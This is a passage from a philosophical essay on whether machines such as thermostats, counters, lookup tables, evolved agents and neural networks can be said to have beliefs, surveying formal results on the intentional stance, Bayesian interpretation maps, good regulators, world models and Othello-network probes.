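Overgaard and Salice deny that thermostats have beliefs because thermostats have no experiences. Anyone who drops the requirement of experience needs another way to avoid attributing beliefs to everything. Dennett illustrates the problem with a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is. If every system fits some description of this sort, we seem to learn nothing about a pill-fetching robot from being told that it has beliefs.

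An attribution of belief is trivial if it is consistent with a system's behaviour but adds nothing to a description of that behaviour. Attributing beliefs to the lectern is trivial in this sense, but Dennett thought that attributing them to more interesting systems is not. Whether he was right is partly a mathematical question, because once we define exactly when an attribution fits a system, we can ask which systems have fitting attributions and how many each has.

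### A goal for every policy

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines when a system can be treated as if it had beliefs and a goal, and takes no position on whether it really has them. The paper assumes that an observer knows the system's policy, which is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, for every history of inputs. The observer ignores how the system works inside.

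The observer then imagines an environment for the system and adds a success signal that may occur at any step but that the system never receives. The goal is for success to occur at least once. If no other policy would have a better chance of success in that environment than the system's own, the observer may attribute to the system the belief that it is in such an environment and the goal of succeeding there. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, because a rational system can be badly misinformed.

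In symbols, let π be the policy, let ε be the imagined environment together with its success signal, and let S(π, ε) be the chance that success occurs at least once. The observer may attribute ε to the system if

S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every other policy π′.

Every system passes this test for some ε. For example, the observer can imagine an environment in which success comes at the first step whatever the system does. A working thermostat, a broken thermostat, a lectern and a machine that acts at random are all perfectly rational in that environment, since none of them could do any better. The attribution is compatible with all possible behaviour, so it gives no information about the system.

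Under a stricter test, an attribution must make a system's policy the only best one, so that anyone who knew the attribution could work out exactly what the system would do. This requires S(π, ε) > S(π′, ε) for every other policy π′. McGregor and colleagues report that a policy passes this test for some ε if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

A random policy fails because it can't be the only best policy. Suppose a robot goes left 30 per cent of the time and right 70 per cent of the time. If going left succeeds with chance a and going right succeeds with chance b, its overall chance of success is 0.3a + 0.7b. This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the larger of a and b. If a and b differ, a robot that always goes to the better side will do better. If they are equal, a robot that always goes left will do just as well.

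For a deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment in which any other action immediately and permanently rules out success. Suppose a thermostat checks the room once a minute and the readings are random. Each minute, a coin toss decides whether the thermostat succeeds, but only if every command it has given so far is the one a working thermostat would give. A thermostat that never gives a wrong command will eventually succeed with probability 1. One that gives a wrong command in the first minute has no chance, and one that first does so in the fourth minute has had three tosses, which give it a 7/8 chance. The working thermostat's policy is therefore the only optimal one.

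On this attribution, the thermostat heats a cold room because it believes it will otherwise lose its chance of success. An observer could construct the same kind of attribution for a thermostat with its wires crossed, which heats hot rooms and lets cold ones get colder. The observer could also construct one for the giant lookup table, although the description of the imagined environment would have to include the whole table. Each attribution excludes every policy except one, but it is still trivial because the observer had to know the policy already to construct it.

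Requiring the real environment isn't enough to block the trick, because the readings could come from a real living room while the coin tosses remained part of the goal. We would also have to restrict the goals, for instance to goals about the room's temperature. The crossed thermostat would then no longer count as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. It might still count as trying to make the room as hot or as cold as possible, but that description could at least be informative.

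McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Every deterministic system behaves like an ideal agent of some kind, so behaving like one does not identify a system as an agent. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) therefore question whether anyone could distinguish agents from non-agents by observation, even in principle. They also concede that the framework cannot determine which of the permitted attributions is better or more natural. They suspect that it will rarely if ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that any other action would be fatal to its goal. The theorem does not support that suspicion, though McCarthy's preference for economical maps might.

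The link between deterministic policies and unique attributions also depends on comparing a policy with every other possible policy, including many that a simple machine has too little memory to follow. The companion paper discusses a version of a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simplified form, the driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns, he leaves the road too early, and if he never turns, he misses his exit. If he turns with probability q at each junction, he succeeds with probability (1 − q) × q, which is highest, at 25 per cent, when q is 1/2. The single best policy for a driver with no memory is therefore a random one. McGregor and colleagues think such limits may help explain why some attributions are better than others, but they have only begun to study them.

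### Beliefs that have to follow Bayes' rule

If almost anything fits a system's outward behaviour, we might learn more from its inner states, which McCarthy's interpretation maps were meant to describe. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) uses stricter maps. Each inner state gets a set of probabilities for hypotheses about the outside world, and the observer also attributes to the machine a model of how the world produces its inputs. Whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the probabilities must change as Bayes' rule requires.

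Bayes' rule is the standard formula for learning from evidence. A hypothesis gains probability if it made the evidence more likely than the other hypotheses did, and loses probability if it made the evidence less likely. Write ψ(h | y) for the probability that the map gives to hypothesis h when the machine is in state y, and φ(s | h) for the chance of input s if h is true. In the simplest case, where the hypotheses are about something that does not change, the condition is that if the machine can move from y to y′ on input s, then

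ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) / ψ(s | y),

where ψ(s | y) is the chance that the machine gave to s beforehand. If that chance was zero, Bayes' rule gives no answer, and Virgo and colleagues allow the machine to move to any belief whatever.

A map is consistent if it always satisfies this condition, but consistency does not require truth. The machine may be in a world quite unlike the one in the model, and reason correctly but reach false conclusions.

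Every machine has a trivial map, which assigns the same belief, expressed as probabilities, to all its states. Virgo and colleagues show that a large class of machines have only this map. Suppose a machine has finitely many states and might move from any state to any other on any input. After a given input, Bayes' rule allows only one new belief, so the map must assign that belief to every state the machine might enter next. Since the machine might enter any state, all its states must have the same belief, and its state can't represent anything it has learned.

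Unlike the test for policies, this test does exclude some machines, but it seems to exclude the wrong ones. A simple switch might move to one state when its sensor registers cold and to the other when it registers warmth. There is a consistent map on which the switch is certain of the latest reading and has no idea what the next one will be. But if the switch has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in the wrong state on any reading, then either state can follow either state on either reading. Only trivial maps remain, so this rare fault is enough to make the switch lose all its beliefs under the test.

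The condition depends only on which moves are possible, not on how probable they are, so even a very rare error can violate it. Most real devices probably make such errors occasionally, as do brains. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions will exist for machines that follow Bayes' rule only approximately. Some such condition is clearly needed, because one error in a million should barely affect the result of a reasonable test.

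The test is much too easy for machines that never make random errors. If we imagine that the outside world contains a copy of a deterministic machine with at least two states, and that the copy receives the same inputs, we can always infer the copy's state from the machine's own. There is therefore a consistent map from the machine's states to beliefs on which the machine is certain what state the copy is in. The map is nontrivial in the technical sense, because it assigns different beliefs to different states, but we can construct one for a bicycle lock or a music box as well as for a robot.

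### What the counting machine believes

Virgo and colleagues apply their definition to a counting machine with two kinds of input, which we can think of as heads and tails. The machine stores a single value, n, which is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails.

One way to interpret the machine is to suppose that somebody is tossing a biased coin, and that the machine is deciding between two hypotheses. Either the coin lands heads with chance p, where p is more than a half, or it lands heads with chance 1 − p. Suppose the machine starts with even odds. A head is more likely on the first hypothesis by a factor of p/(1 − p), so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that factor. A tail divides the odds by the same factor. A head and a tail therefore cancel out, and the odds in favour of a bias towards heads depend only on n:

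odds = (p/(1 − p))ⁿ.

The next table gives the odds for three values of p, calculated from the formula. Virgo and colleagues do not report these figures.

| n | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 27 to 1 |

The column for p = 1/2 is a trivial interpretation, since the two hypotheses are then the same and no evidence could favour either. The other columns are both informative and both consistent, but they disagree about how confident the machine is. When n is 3, it is either 8 to 1 or 27 to 1 in favour of heads. Nothing about how the machine works could tell us which, because in both cases it just adds and subtracts 1. (The example in the paper uses p = 3/4. The formula printed there for the probabilities contains a slip, as they add up to only 1/2 and favour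 the wrong coin, but the model of the coin implies the odds in the last column.)

Even if p were fixed, more than one interpretation would still be consistent. With p = 3/4, for example, we could interpret the machine as starting at 27 to 1 against a bias towards heads and reaching even odds when n was 3.

The requirement still excludes some interpretations that look reasonable. Suppose the machine were deciding between a bias of 2/3 and a fair coin. One head and one tail have a chance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 on the first hypothesis and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on the second, so they favour the fair coin by 9 to 8. But they return n to its old value, and a machine in the same state must have the same belief, so its belief can't have shifted towards the fair coin. The machine also can't be estimating the bias with every value equally likely at the start, because a head followed by a tail would then be some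 evidence that the coin was roughly fair, which the machine doesn't record.

A second counting machine in the same paper stores the number of heads and the number of tails separately, so we can read it as estimating the coin's bias from scratch. We can also consider only the difference between the two numbers and read the machine as deciding whether the chance of heads is 3/4 or 1/4, as before. The two readings can conflict. After 503 heads and 500 tails, the machine on the first reading estimates the chance of heads at just over 1/2 and is practically certain that it is nowhere near 3/4. On the second reading, it favours 3/4 by 27 to 1, because the only alternative it considers is 1/4. Storing more information has made more interpretations available for this machine without eliminating the old ones.

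The beliefs do not have to be about a coin either. The machine that stores only n could hang beside a shop door, adding 1 when a customer enters and subtracting 1 when a customer leaves. We can then interpret it as certain that three more customers are inside than at opening time. This interpretation is natural if the machine really is beside a door, but it would be just as consistent if the machine were counting coin tosses.

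### Whether the machine's actions would settle it

So far the counting machine doesn't act. If it did, its actions might reveal how confident it was, as the distance Ramsey's walker will go to ask for directions reveals how sure she is of her road. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend interpretation maps to machines that act. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world.) On their definition, the observer attributes both beliefs and a goal to the machine. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule, and in each state the machine must take the action that best serves the goal, given those beliefs.

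Suppose the counting machine can accept or refuse a bet that the coin favours heads. It gains 1 point if it accepts and is right, loses 10 points if it accepts and is wrong, and accepts only when n is 3 or more. If its only goal is to score as many points as possible, it should accept only when the odds are better than 10 to 1. This behaviour fits the interpretation with p = 3/4, where the odds rise from 9 to 1 at n = 2 to 27 to 1 at n = 3. It does not fit the interpretation with p = 2/3, because the machine would then be accepting at odds of only 8 to 1.

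But that assumes we know what the machine wants. Perhaps a loss of 10 points is only six times as bad for it as a gain of 1 point is good. It should then accept when the odds are better than 6 to 1. The interpretation with p = 2/3 now fits, because its odds rise past that threshold, from 4 to 1 up to 8 to 1. The one with p = 3/4 no longer fits, because the machine would already have accepted at odds of 9 to 1. The same behavior can therefore come from a bolder machine with weaker evidence or a more cautious one with stronger evidence.

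McGregor and colleagues describe a case in which the trade-off between beliefs and goals is even more extreme. At the first step, an agent either succeeds and enters environment X, which happens 90 per cent of the time, or fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which has happened. Action A would bring a second success in X, but only action B brings success in Y. The agent's goal is to succeed at least once, so it should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. One observer can say that the agent thinks it is probably in X but doesn't care about succeeding twice. Another can say that it is certain it is in Y, and both attributions fit everything the agent does from then on.

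Dennett asks whether an attribution improves our predictions. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that we already know how the machine physically works, and ask whether the attribution is consistent with that. This makes their test precise, but it allows some peculiar attributions. One can even interpret a machine with no outputs as influencing the world, through actions that exist only in the interpretation.

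### Thermostats, doorstops and detectives

A thermostat, unlike a counter, is a regulator, meaning that it keeps something within limits. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", but their proof covered only some good regulators, and researchers have since built many agents that seem to perform their tasks without any model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove instead that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model.

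In one formal model, an agent and its environment affect each other in deterministic steps. An observer chooses a set G of combined agent and environment states that count as good, such as those in which a thermostat's room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the combined system never leaves once it enters. A good regulator therefore need not succeed from every starting point.

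The agent's beliefs come directly from R. When the agent is in state x, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany x in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

These beliefs have no probabilities and only specify which states of the environment are possible. To update them, the agent must work out where its action would lead from each state it considers possible, then discard any result that conflicts with its new sensor reading. It may then forget some of what it knows, but it may not rule out a state that is still possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if the observer can attribute to it beliefs of this kind according to which its goal is always satisfied.

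They don't work out what the thermostat believes, but we can for a simple one. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heat is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. After each change, the thermostat turns the heat on if the temperature is 20 or below, turns it off if it is 23 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. Once the heat comes on at 20 degrees, the room warms to 23, cools to 20, and keeps repeating this cycle. We can take R to be just this cycle, or the largest set from which the room stays between 19 and 25 degrees.

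| State of the thermostat | Believed temperature, if R is the cycle | Believed temperature, if R is the largest set |
|---|---|---|
| Heat on | 20, 21 or 22 | 19 to 24 |
| Heat off | 21, 22 or 23 | 20 to 25 |

The beliefs in the middle column change as the theorem requires. With the heat on, the thermostat believes the temperature is 20, 21 or 22, so a minute later the temperature should be 21, 22 or 23. If the sensor reading turns off the heat, only 23 is possible, which agrees with the belief for "heat off". If the heat stays on, the temperature must be 21 or 22. The belief for "heat on" also includes 20, so the thermostat has lost some information, but it hasn't ruled out any temperature that is still possible.

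Both columns are legitimate, so the theorem does not determine how precise the thermostat's beliefs are. Neither column contains the belief that the room is too cold, which made McCarthy's thermostat famous, because a good regulator on this interpretation always believes that its goal is satisfied. Suppose someone opens the windows on a winter night and the room drops to 10 degrees with the heat on. McCarthy would say that the thermostat correctly believes that the room is too cold, but on the table's interpretation, it wrongly believes that the room is at about 21. McCarthy's attribution is clearly better than the theorem's for explaining why the heat is on.

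The theorem also applies to things that do even less than a thermostat. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop, which does its job just by existing. It has only one state, so the observer can assign it only one belief: that the door and everything around it are in some state from which all will go well. That belief may be complicated if the surroundings are, but it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. A detective who interviews witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme. The beliefs that the theorem assigns to her would change with each clue, and they should match what she knows about the case.

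The simple thermostat falls between the two but is much closer to the doorstop. The beliefs that go with its two states mostly overlap. For most of the cycle the temperature is 21 or 22, and the state of the switch does not indicate which. It indicates only whether the room is warming or cooling, which follows from whether the heat is on.

The words "if and only if" limit what the theorem shows about belief. The agent's beliefs are the set R under another name, and its goal is the set G, so someone who already knows how the thermostat regulates the room learns nothing more by attributing beliefs to it. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer contributes a good deal, including where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it is supposed to do it. But they add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.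 A thermostat that lets the room freeze from every starting point has no set R, so nobody can interpret it as successfully regulating that room.

### What an attribution has to rule out

A specific attribution of beliefs and goals can be false even if every system has some consistent attribution. Similarly, every finite list of numbers fits some formula, but the claim that a particular list consists of the squares of the whole numbers could still be false. If a thermostat's wires were crossed, it would be false to say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and takes its sensor to be accurate. But if having beliefs and a goal requires only a consistent attribution, the claim that a thermostat has some beliefs and some goal would be true whether or not its wires were crossed.

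Consistency is therefore too easy to satisfy to be all of condition C, which stands for whatever belief requires apart from experience. The theorems show that someone who argues "we can consistently describe this robot as believing that the pills are in the drawer, so it believes it" has left out a premise. Dennett, McCarthy and the functionalists all require more than consistency, and none of the theorems shows that a machine which meets their further requirements has only trivial beliefs.

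Uniqueness is a more serious problem. On McCarthy's definition, a machine believes only what all the reasonably good maps attribute to it, and he expected such maps to agree. But the counting machine that stores two numbers has maps that contradict each other, even though it can pass through infinitely many states. One of these maps may fail McCarthy's other criteria for being reasonably good. If neither does, then on his definition the machine has no belief about how likely heads is, even after a thousand tosses.

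Having several consistent interpretations doesn't show that a machine believes nothing. As McGregor and colleagues note, a person's choices don't reveal her beliefs and preferences separately either. If this ambiguity meant that there was no fact about what the counting machine believed, there might be no fact about what Ramsey's walker believed either. We usually decide between interpretations of a person using evidence besides her choices, such as what she has seen and what people generally want.

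In a footnote, Virgo and colleagues leave open that a wider context might single out one interpretation of a machine, for instance if a designer intended that interpretation or evolution selected for it. If a shop owner hangs the counting machine beside the door to track how many customers are inside, we have an obvious reason to interpret its count as the number of customers. That reason comes from where the machine hangs and what the owner wants it for, and we could not find it by studying how the machine adds and subtracts 1.

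## Whether two machines that behave alike can differ in what they believe

The counting machine adds 1 for each head and subtracts 1 for each tail. Another machine could give the same answers without doing any arithmetic, by looking up each sequence of heads and tails in a prepared list. If beliefs depend only on what a machine does and would do, the two machines believe the same things. If beliefs also depend on how a machine produces its behaviour, one of them might have a belief that the other lacks.

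### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether a machine is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, depends partly on how it works inside. Block was attacking the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He imagined a machine that looks up its answers in a list. Programmers have filled the list with every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies make sense. To keep those replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

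When someone types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. If the programmers have done their job, it responds sensibly for the whole hour, so it is intelligent according to the view Block was attacking. But he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the credit would belong to the programmer who thought of the pun and put it on the list.

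Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would take him for a genius until we learned how he chose his moves, so our judgement of someone's intelligence can depend on how he produces his performance. Block would still call Martians intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours. He only wants to exclude certain ways of producing behaviour.

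Block's argument extends to belief, since something with no thought presumably has no beliefs. It also extends to machines that don't talk. He argues that a robot's senses could deliver only finitely many different signals in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a movement for every sequence of signals. Such a robot could go to the second drawer for the pills, find it empty and call a nurse, with every step coming from the list.

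*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This can be right only if the machine's behaviour differs from an intelligent speaker's. Block considers two possible differences. The machine can't discuss news that broke after the programmers finished the list, and it has nothing to say once the hour is over. He answers that an intelligent castaway doesn't know the news either, and that no human can converse forever. These are good answers, though the second works only if the programmers know in advance how long the conversation might last.

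### Tables small enough to build

A more common objection is that Block's machine could not exist. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the programmers would have to consider 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. Someone who wants a theory of belief for actual machines could reject this reply and ignore a machine that could not be built.

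However, lookup tables for simple agents do fit. Suppose the counting machine receives one head or tail at each step and, after the last step, outputs the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. The next table compares how many histories a lookup table must list with how many values a counter must be able to store.

| Steps | Histories to list | Values the counter needs |
|---|---|---|
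| 10 | 1,024 | 21 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 41 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 61 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 201 |

After 20 steps the count can be anything from −20 to 20, which is 41 values. Each value fits in six bits, so the lookup table for 20 steps takes up about three-quarters of a megabyte and would fit many times over on an ordinary memory card. The grid robot's rule controller is an even smaller table. It chooses among 12 stored routes and matches the route controller in every case its engineer planned for.

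The objection that Block's lookup table is physically impossible therefore fails for the simple machines discussed here. But his example is also less persuasive when scaled down. It is less striking that a table could match a counter than that it could match an ordinary speaker, because hardly anyone is sure that a counter has beliefs, while everyone agrees that the speaker has thoughts.

### Whether the table has the counter's beliefs

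On Dennett's definition, the counter and the table have the same beliefs, because we can predict both equally well from the intentional stance. On Schwitzgebel's account, they also have the same beliefs*, because their dispositions match. Anyone who rejects this conclusion for Block's conversation machine has to add a condition about how a believer works inside.

McCarthy's interpretation maps refer to inner states, but they may not separate the two machines either. The table machine has to keep its place in the list, and its place changes with every toss. After 12 heads and 8 tails, the counter is at 4, but those tosses can come in 125,970 different orders, each with its own place in the list. An observer can still write a map that assigns the same belief to all of those places, that heads are ahead by four.

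Functionalists can distinguish the machines by adding a task, as they do with the grid robot's two controllers. Suppose the owner wants a machine that announces only which side is ahead. An engineer can add a rule to the counter that makes it announce "heads" whenever the count is above zero. For the table, she has to write another million answers. A defender of the purely behavioural view could object that any machine will behave differently if an engineer changes it. That is true, but the size of the change matters. The engineer only adds a use for the counter's existing record, but she has to replace nearly all of the table.

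Representationalists would also deny that the table has beliefs. It might contain the words "heads are ahead by four" 125,970 times, but it never infers anything from them. The same is true of Block's conversation machine, even though its list is full of true sentences.

Storing answers in a table does not by itself rule out belief. The charging robot also keeps a small table of values, but it learned them from its own trips to the charger. Block allows that a machine designed by people can have intelligence of its own if they gave it ways to learn and solve problems. His argument is therefore strongest against machines that only repeat answers someone else worked out. It leaves open whether a machine that learned every entry on its own could have beliefs, though Dretske's theory gives some reason to think it could.

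### Agents with no evident inner model

Block's machine has far more inside it than it seems to need, but some machines have surprisingly little. In a book from the 1980s, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles, one of which has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, and brighter light makes the motor run faster. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. It speeds up as it gets closer, as though it wanted to hit the lamp. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side instead, the vehicle turns away.

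The vehicle stores nothing about the lamp, though an onlooker might say it believes there is a lamp on its left. If someone switches the lamp off, the motors stop, and nothing inside the vehicle depends on where the lamp was. Like the thermostat, the vehicle also fails Bennett's unity condition. The case for saying it has beliefs is weaker than the case for a robot that drives towards a lamp it can no longer see.

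Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyses a harder case, a simulated agent with inner states that outlast what it senses. The agent moves left and right while objects fall towards it, and its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven rays measure how far away an object is in different directions, and 14 simulated neurons control the agent: seven for sensing, two for movement and five in between. Beer set the strengths of the connections with an evolutionary procedure that made small changes to them and kept those that improved the agent's score.

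After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 starting positions used to evolve it and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones. It moves under the object, sweeps back and forth beneath it, and then either settles there or moves away. If a diamond falls exactly above its centre, the agent cannot avoid catching it, because its body and neurons are perfectly symmetrical and nothing makes it go one way rather than the other.

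Beer added and removed corners to test what the agent was responding to. A corner on either side was enough to make it avoid an object, while the corner pointing down at it made very little difference. Further tests showed that the agent mainly responded to width. It caught objects up to about 33 units wide and avoided most wider ones, which was enough to distinguish the circles, which were 30 units wide, from the diamonds, which were about 42. Yet Beer found no neurons that detected circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of neurons represented width.

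Beer also swapped circles for diamonds, and diamonds for circles, while they were falling. The agent seemed to commit to a response and then become uncommitted several times, and its response became stable only when it had almost finished moving. So it is hard to identify a moment when the agent came to believe that the object was a circle. Beer prefers to describe the neurons as shaping how the agent moves and how it will respond to what it senses next. When the agent wrongly avoids a circle, he sees the error as a loss of coordination between agent and object rather than a false representation.

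Clark notes in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* that behaviour like this seems at first to suit a more traditional explanation, which would break the problem into parts. Suppose an engineer built another agent that measured an object's width, stored "narrow" or "wide" in a memory cell, and then moved accordingly, and that it could score just as well as the evolved agent. A representationalist might say that the engineered agent believes the object is narrow, but would have no reason to say the same of the evolved agent.

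The two agents would not behave alike in every circumstance. If someone replaced a circle with a diamond after the second agent had filled its memory cell, that agent would still move to catch the diamond, whereas the evolved agent might change course. They would match on the task but differ in some dispositions, so Schwitzgebel could distinguish them without looking inside. Block's argument needs a much closer match in behavior, and real machines that work very differently inside rarely match that closely unless someone builds them to.

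Beer's result also comes from a task that requires little memory, because the object stays in view. Beer grants that this criticism has some truth. Virgo and colleagues place Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agent somewhere between a doorstop and a detective, since such agents rely partly on their own inner states and partly on their surroundings.

### What an agent with many goals must contain

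Catching circles is a single task, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can achieve many different goals must contain a model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. They use "model" to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. For any goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible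 chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, its chance must be at least 90 per cent of the best possible.

The proof works by offering the agent choices and inferring the probabilities from what it chooses. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70 per cent of the time, but we don't know this figure. We ask the robot to raise either its left arm or its right arm, then press the button ten times. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times, and if it raises its right arm, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times.

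When k is 6, the right arm is the better choice, with a 65 per cent chance of success. When k is 7, the left arm is better, with a 62 per cent chance. A robot that always makes the best choice will therefore switch arms between 6 and 7. We can work out from that switch alone that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. If we ask about 100 presses instead of ten, we can find the figure to within about one percentage point.

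For agents that are less than perfect, Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error. If P is the true probability, the estimate satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error falls from about 0.22 when n is 11 to about 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that can achieve longer sequences of subgoals must therefore contain a more accurate model. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

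The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only ever have to achieve something with their very next action. If such an agent chooses between two buttons, its choice shows at most which is more likely to work. It would choose the same button whether the chances were 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any information about how large the probabilities are. The theorem also doesn't apply to thermostats, Braitenberg's vehicles or Beer's agent, because none of them can take on a wide range of goals.

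### Why a recoverable model is not yet a belief

The theorem applies to an agent's policy, whatever mechanism produces it, so it gives less support than it seems to for the view that behaviour limits what can be inside a machine. If two machines behave exactly alike, we can recover the same model from both, even if one is a lookup table. An engineer who knew about the door could give a robot a card that read "raise the right arm if k is 6 or less, otherwise the left". We could then infer the door's probability from the robot's choices, though the robot might never use that information for anything except choosing an arm.

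Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They claim that the model is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their method also recovers facts about the real environment, whereas beliefs can be false. They describe a variant that would recover an agent's own, possibly mistaken, model. But they must assume that the agent has such a model and acts fairly consistently with it, which someone who doubts that a machine has beliefs won't grant.

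*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and agents that can't see the whole state, provided δ is below a half. Cifuentes points out that the result is odd when every state looks the same to the agent. We can still recover the probabilities from an optimal agent, although it may achieve a goal without being able to tell. After its first choice, such an agent can even succeed by moving at random. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This makes it still harder to treat every recoverable model as a set of beliefs.

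### The board inside an Othello network

Researchers can test whether a machine uses information about the world by looking inside it and changing what they find. The best-known early example involves Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's black and white discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They then trained a probe, a much smaller network, to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc. The best probe misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter for probes of a network that had not learned the game.

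They also altered the network's inner activity to match a slightly different board. Its predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, as they should if it was using an inner record of the position. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that an even simpler probe worked well if it labelled discs as the moving player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

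Richens and colleagues object that when researchers train a probe, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or in both together. The altered boards partly answer this objection, because the probe doesn't predict the moves. Later work has looked for more than a record of the present position. Richens and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bush and colleagues as evidence that agents without a built-in model may learn to plan. The agent in that study plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle similar to what Shakey did with a planner its programmers had written.

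Researchers call both the Othello network's board and the probabilities in Richens and colleagues' theorem "world models", but they are different things. A record of where the discs are need not predict what a move would do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term still surprisingly ambiguous, since people also use it for video generators and learned simulators. Finding a world model in a machine therefore does not by itself show that the machine has beliefs.

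### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding when an inner state of a language model is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They draw on experiments that show the limits of using any one criterion alone. The criteria also help explain what the Othello network has that the lookup table lacks.

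- **Accuracy:** The network's inner board usually matches the real position. Occasional errors don't count against it, since beliefs can be false.
- **Coherence:** The network should not represent a square as both black and empty. A probe that has to choose one label for each square can't detect this kind of conflict, so a better test is whether the inner board after a move follows from the board before it.
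- **Uniformity:** The same pattern of activity should stand for the same thing in different games, and at the start of a game as well as near the end.
- **Use:** The network should rely on the inner board when it predicts a move, which is what the experiments with altered boards tested.

Suppose a machine played Othello from a lookup table that listed a legal move for every possible game. Its place in the list would determine the position perfectly, and moving it to another place would change its later moves, so it would do well on accuracy and, in a sense, on use. But the places where the corner held a black disc would have no common feature that stood for that disc. To work out the board from the machine's place in the list, an observer would have to replay the game or consult another list just as long. Uniformity is therefore the criterion that most clearly separates the table from the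 network. The counter and the table of coin tosses differ in the same way, since the counter has a single value where the table has 125,970 places.

Even if the Othello network meets all four criteria, its inner board is used only to predict legal moves, not to win. A robot vacuum's map is simpler but serves more than one goal, so by the functionalists' standard the vacuum may be closer to having beliefs. An engineer could narrow the gap by adding a second program that reads the same inner board and uses it to choose good moves for either player. The network's record of the discs would then be useful for winning or deliberately losing, as well as for predicting legal moves.

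## When an attribution of belief is more than a tool for prediction

An attribution can help us predict behaviour without being true. We can predict some of the Othello network's moves by saying that it takes a corner to be black, but we can also predict that a stone will fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) object in *Agents and Devices* that we would then have to explain why the stone follows a parabola and not some other path, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly.

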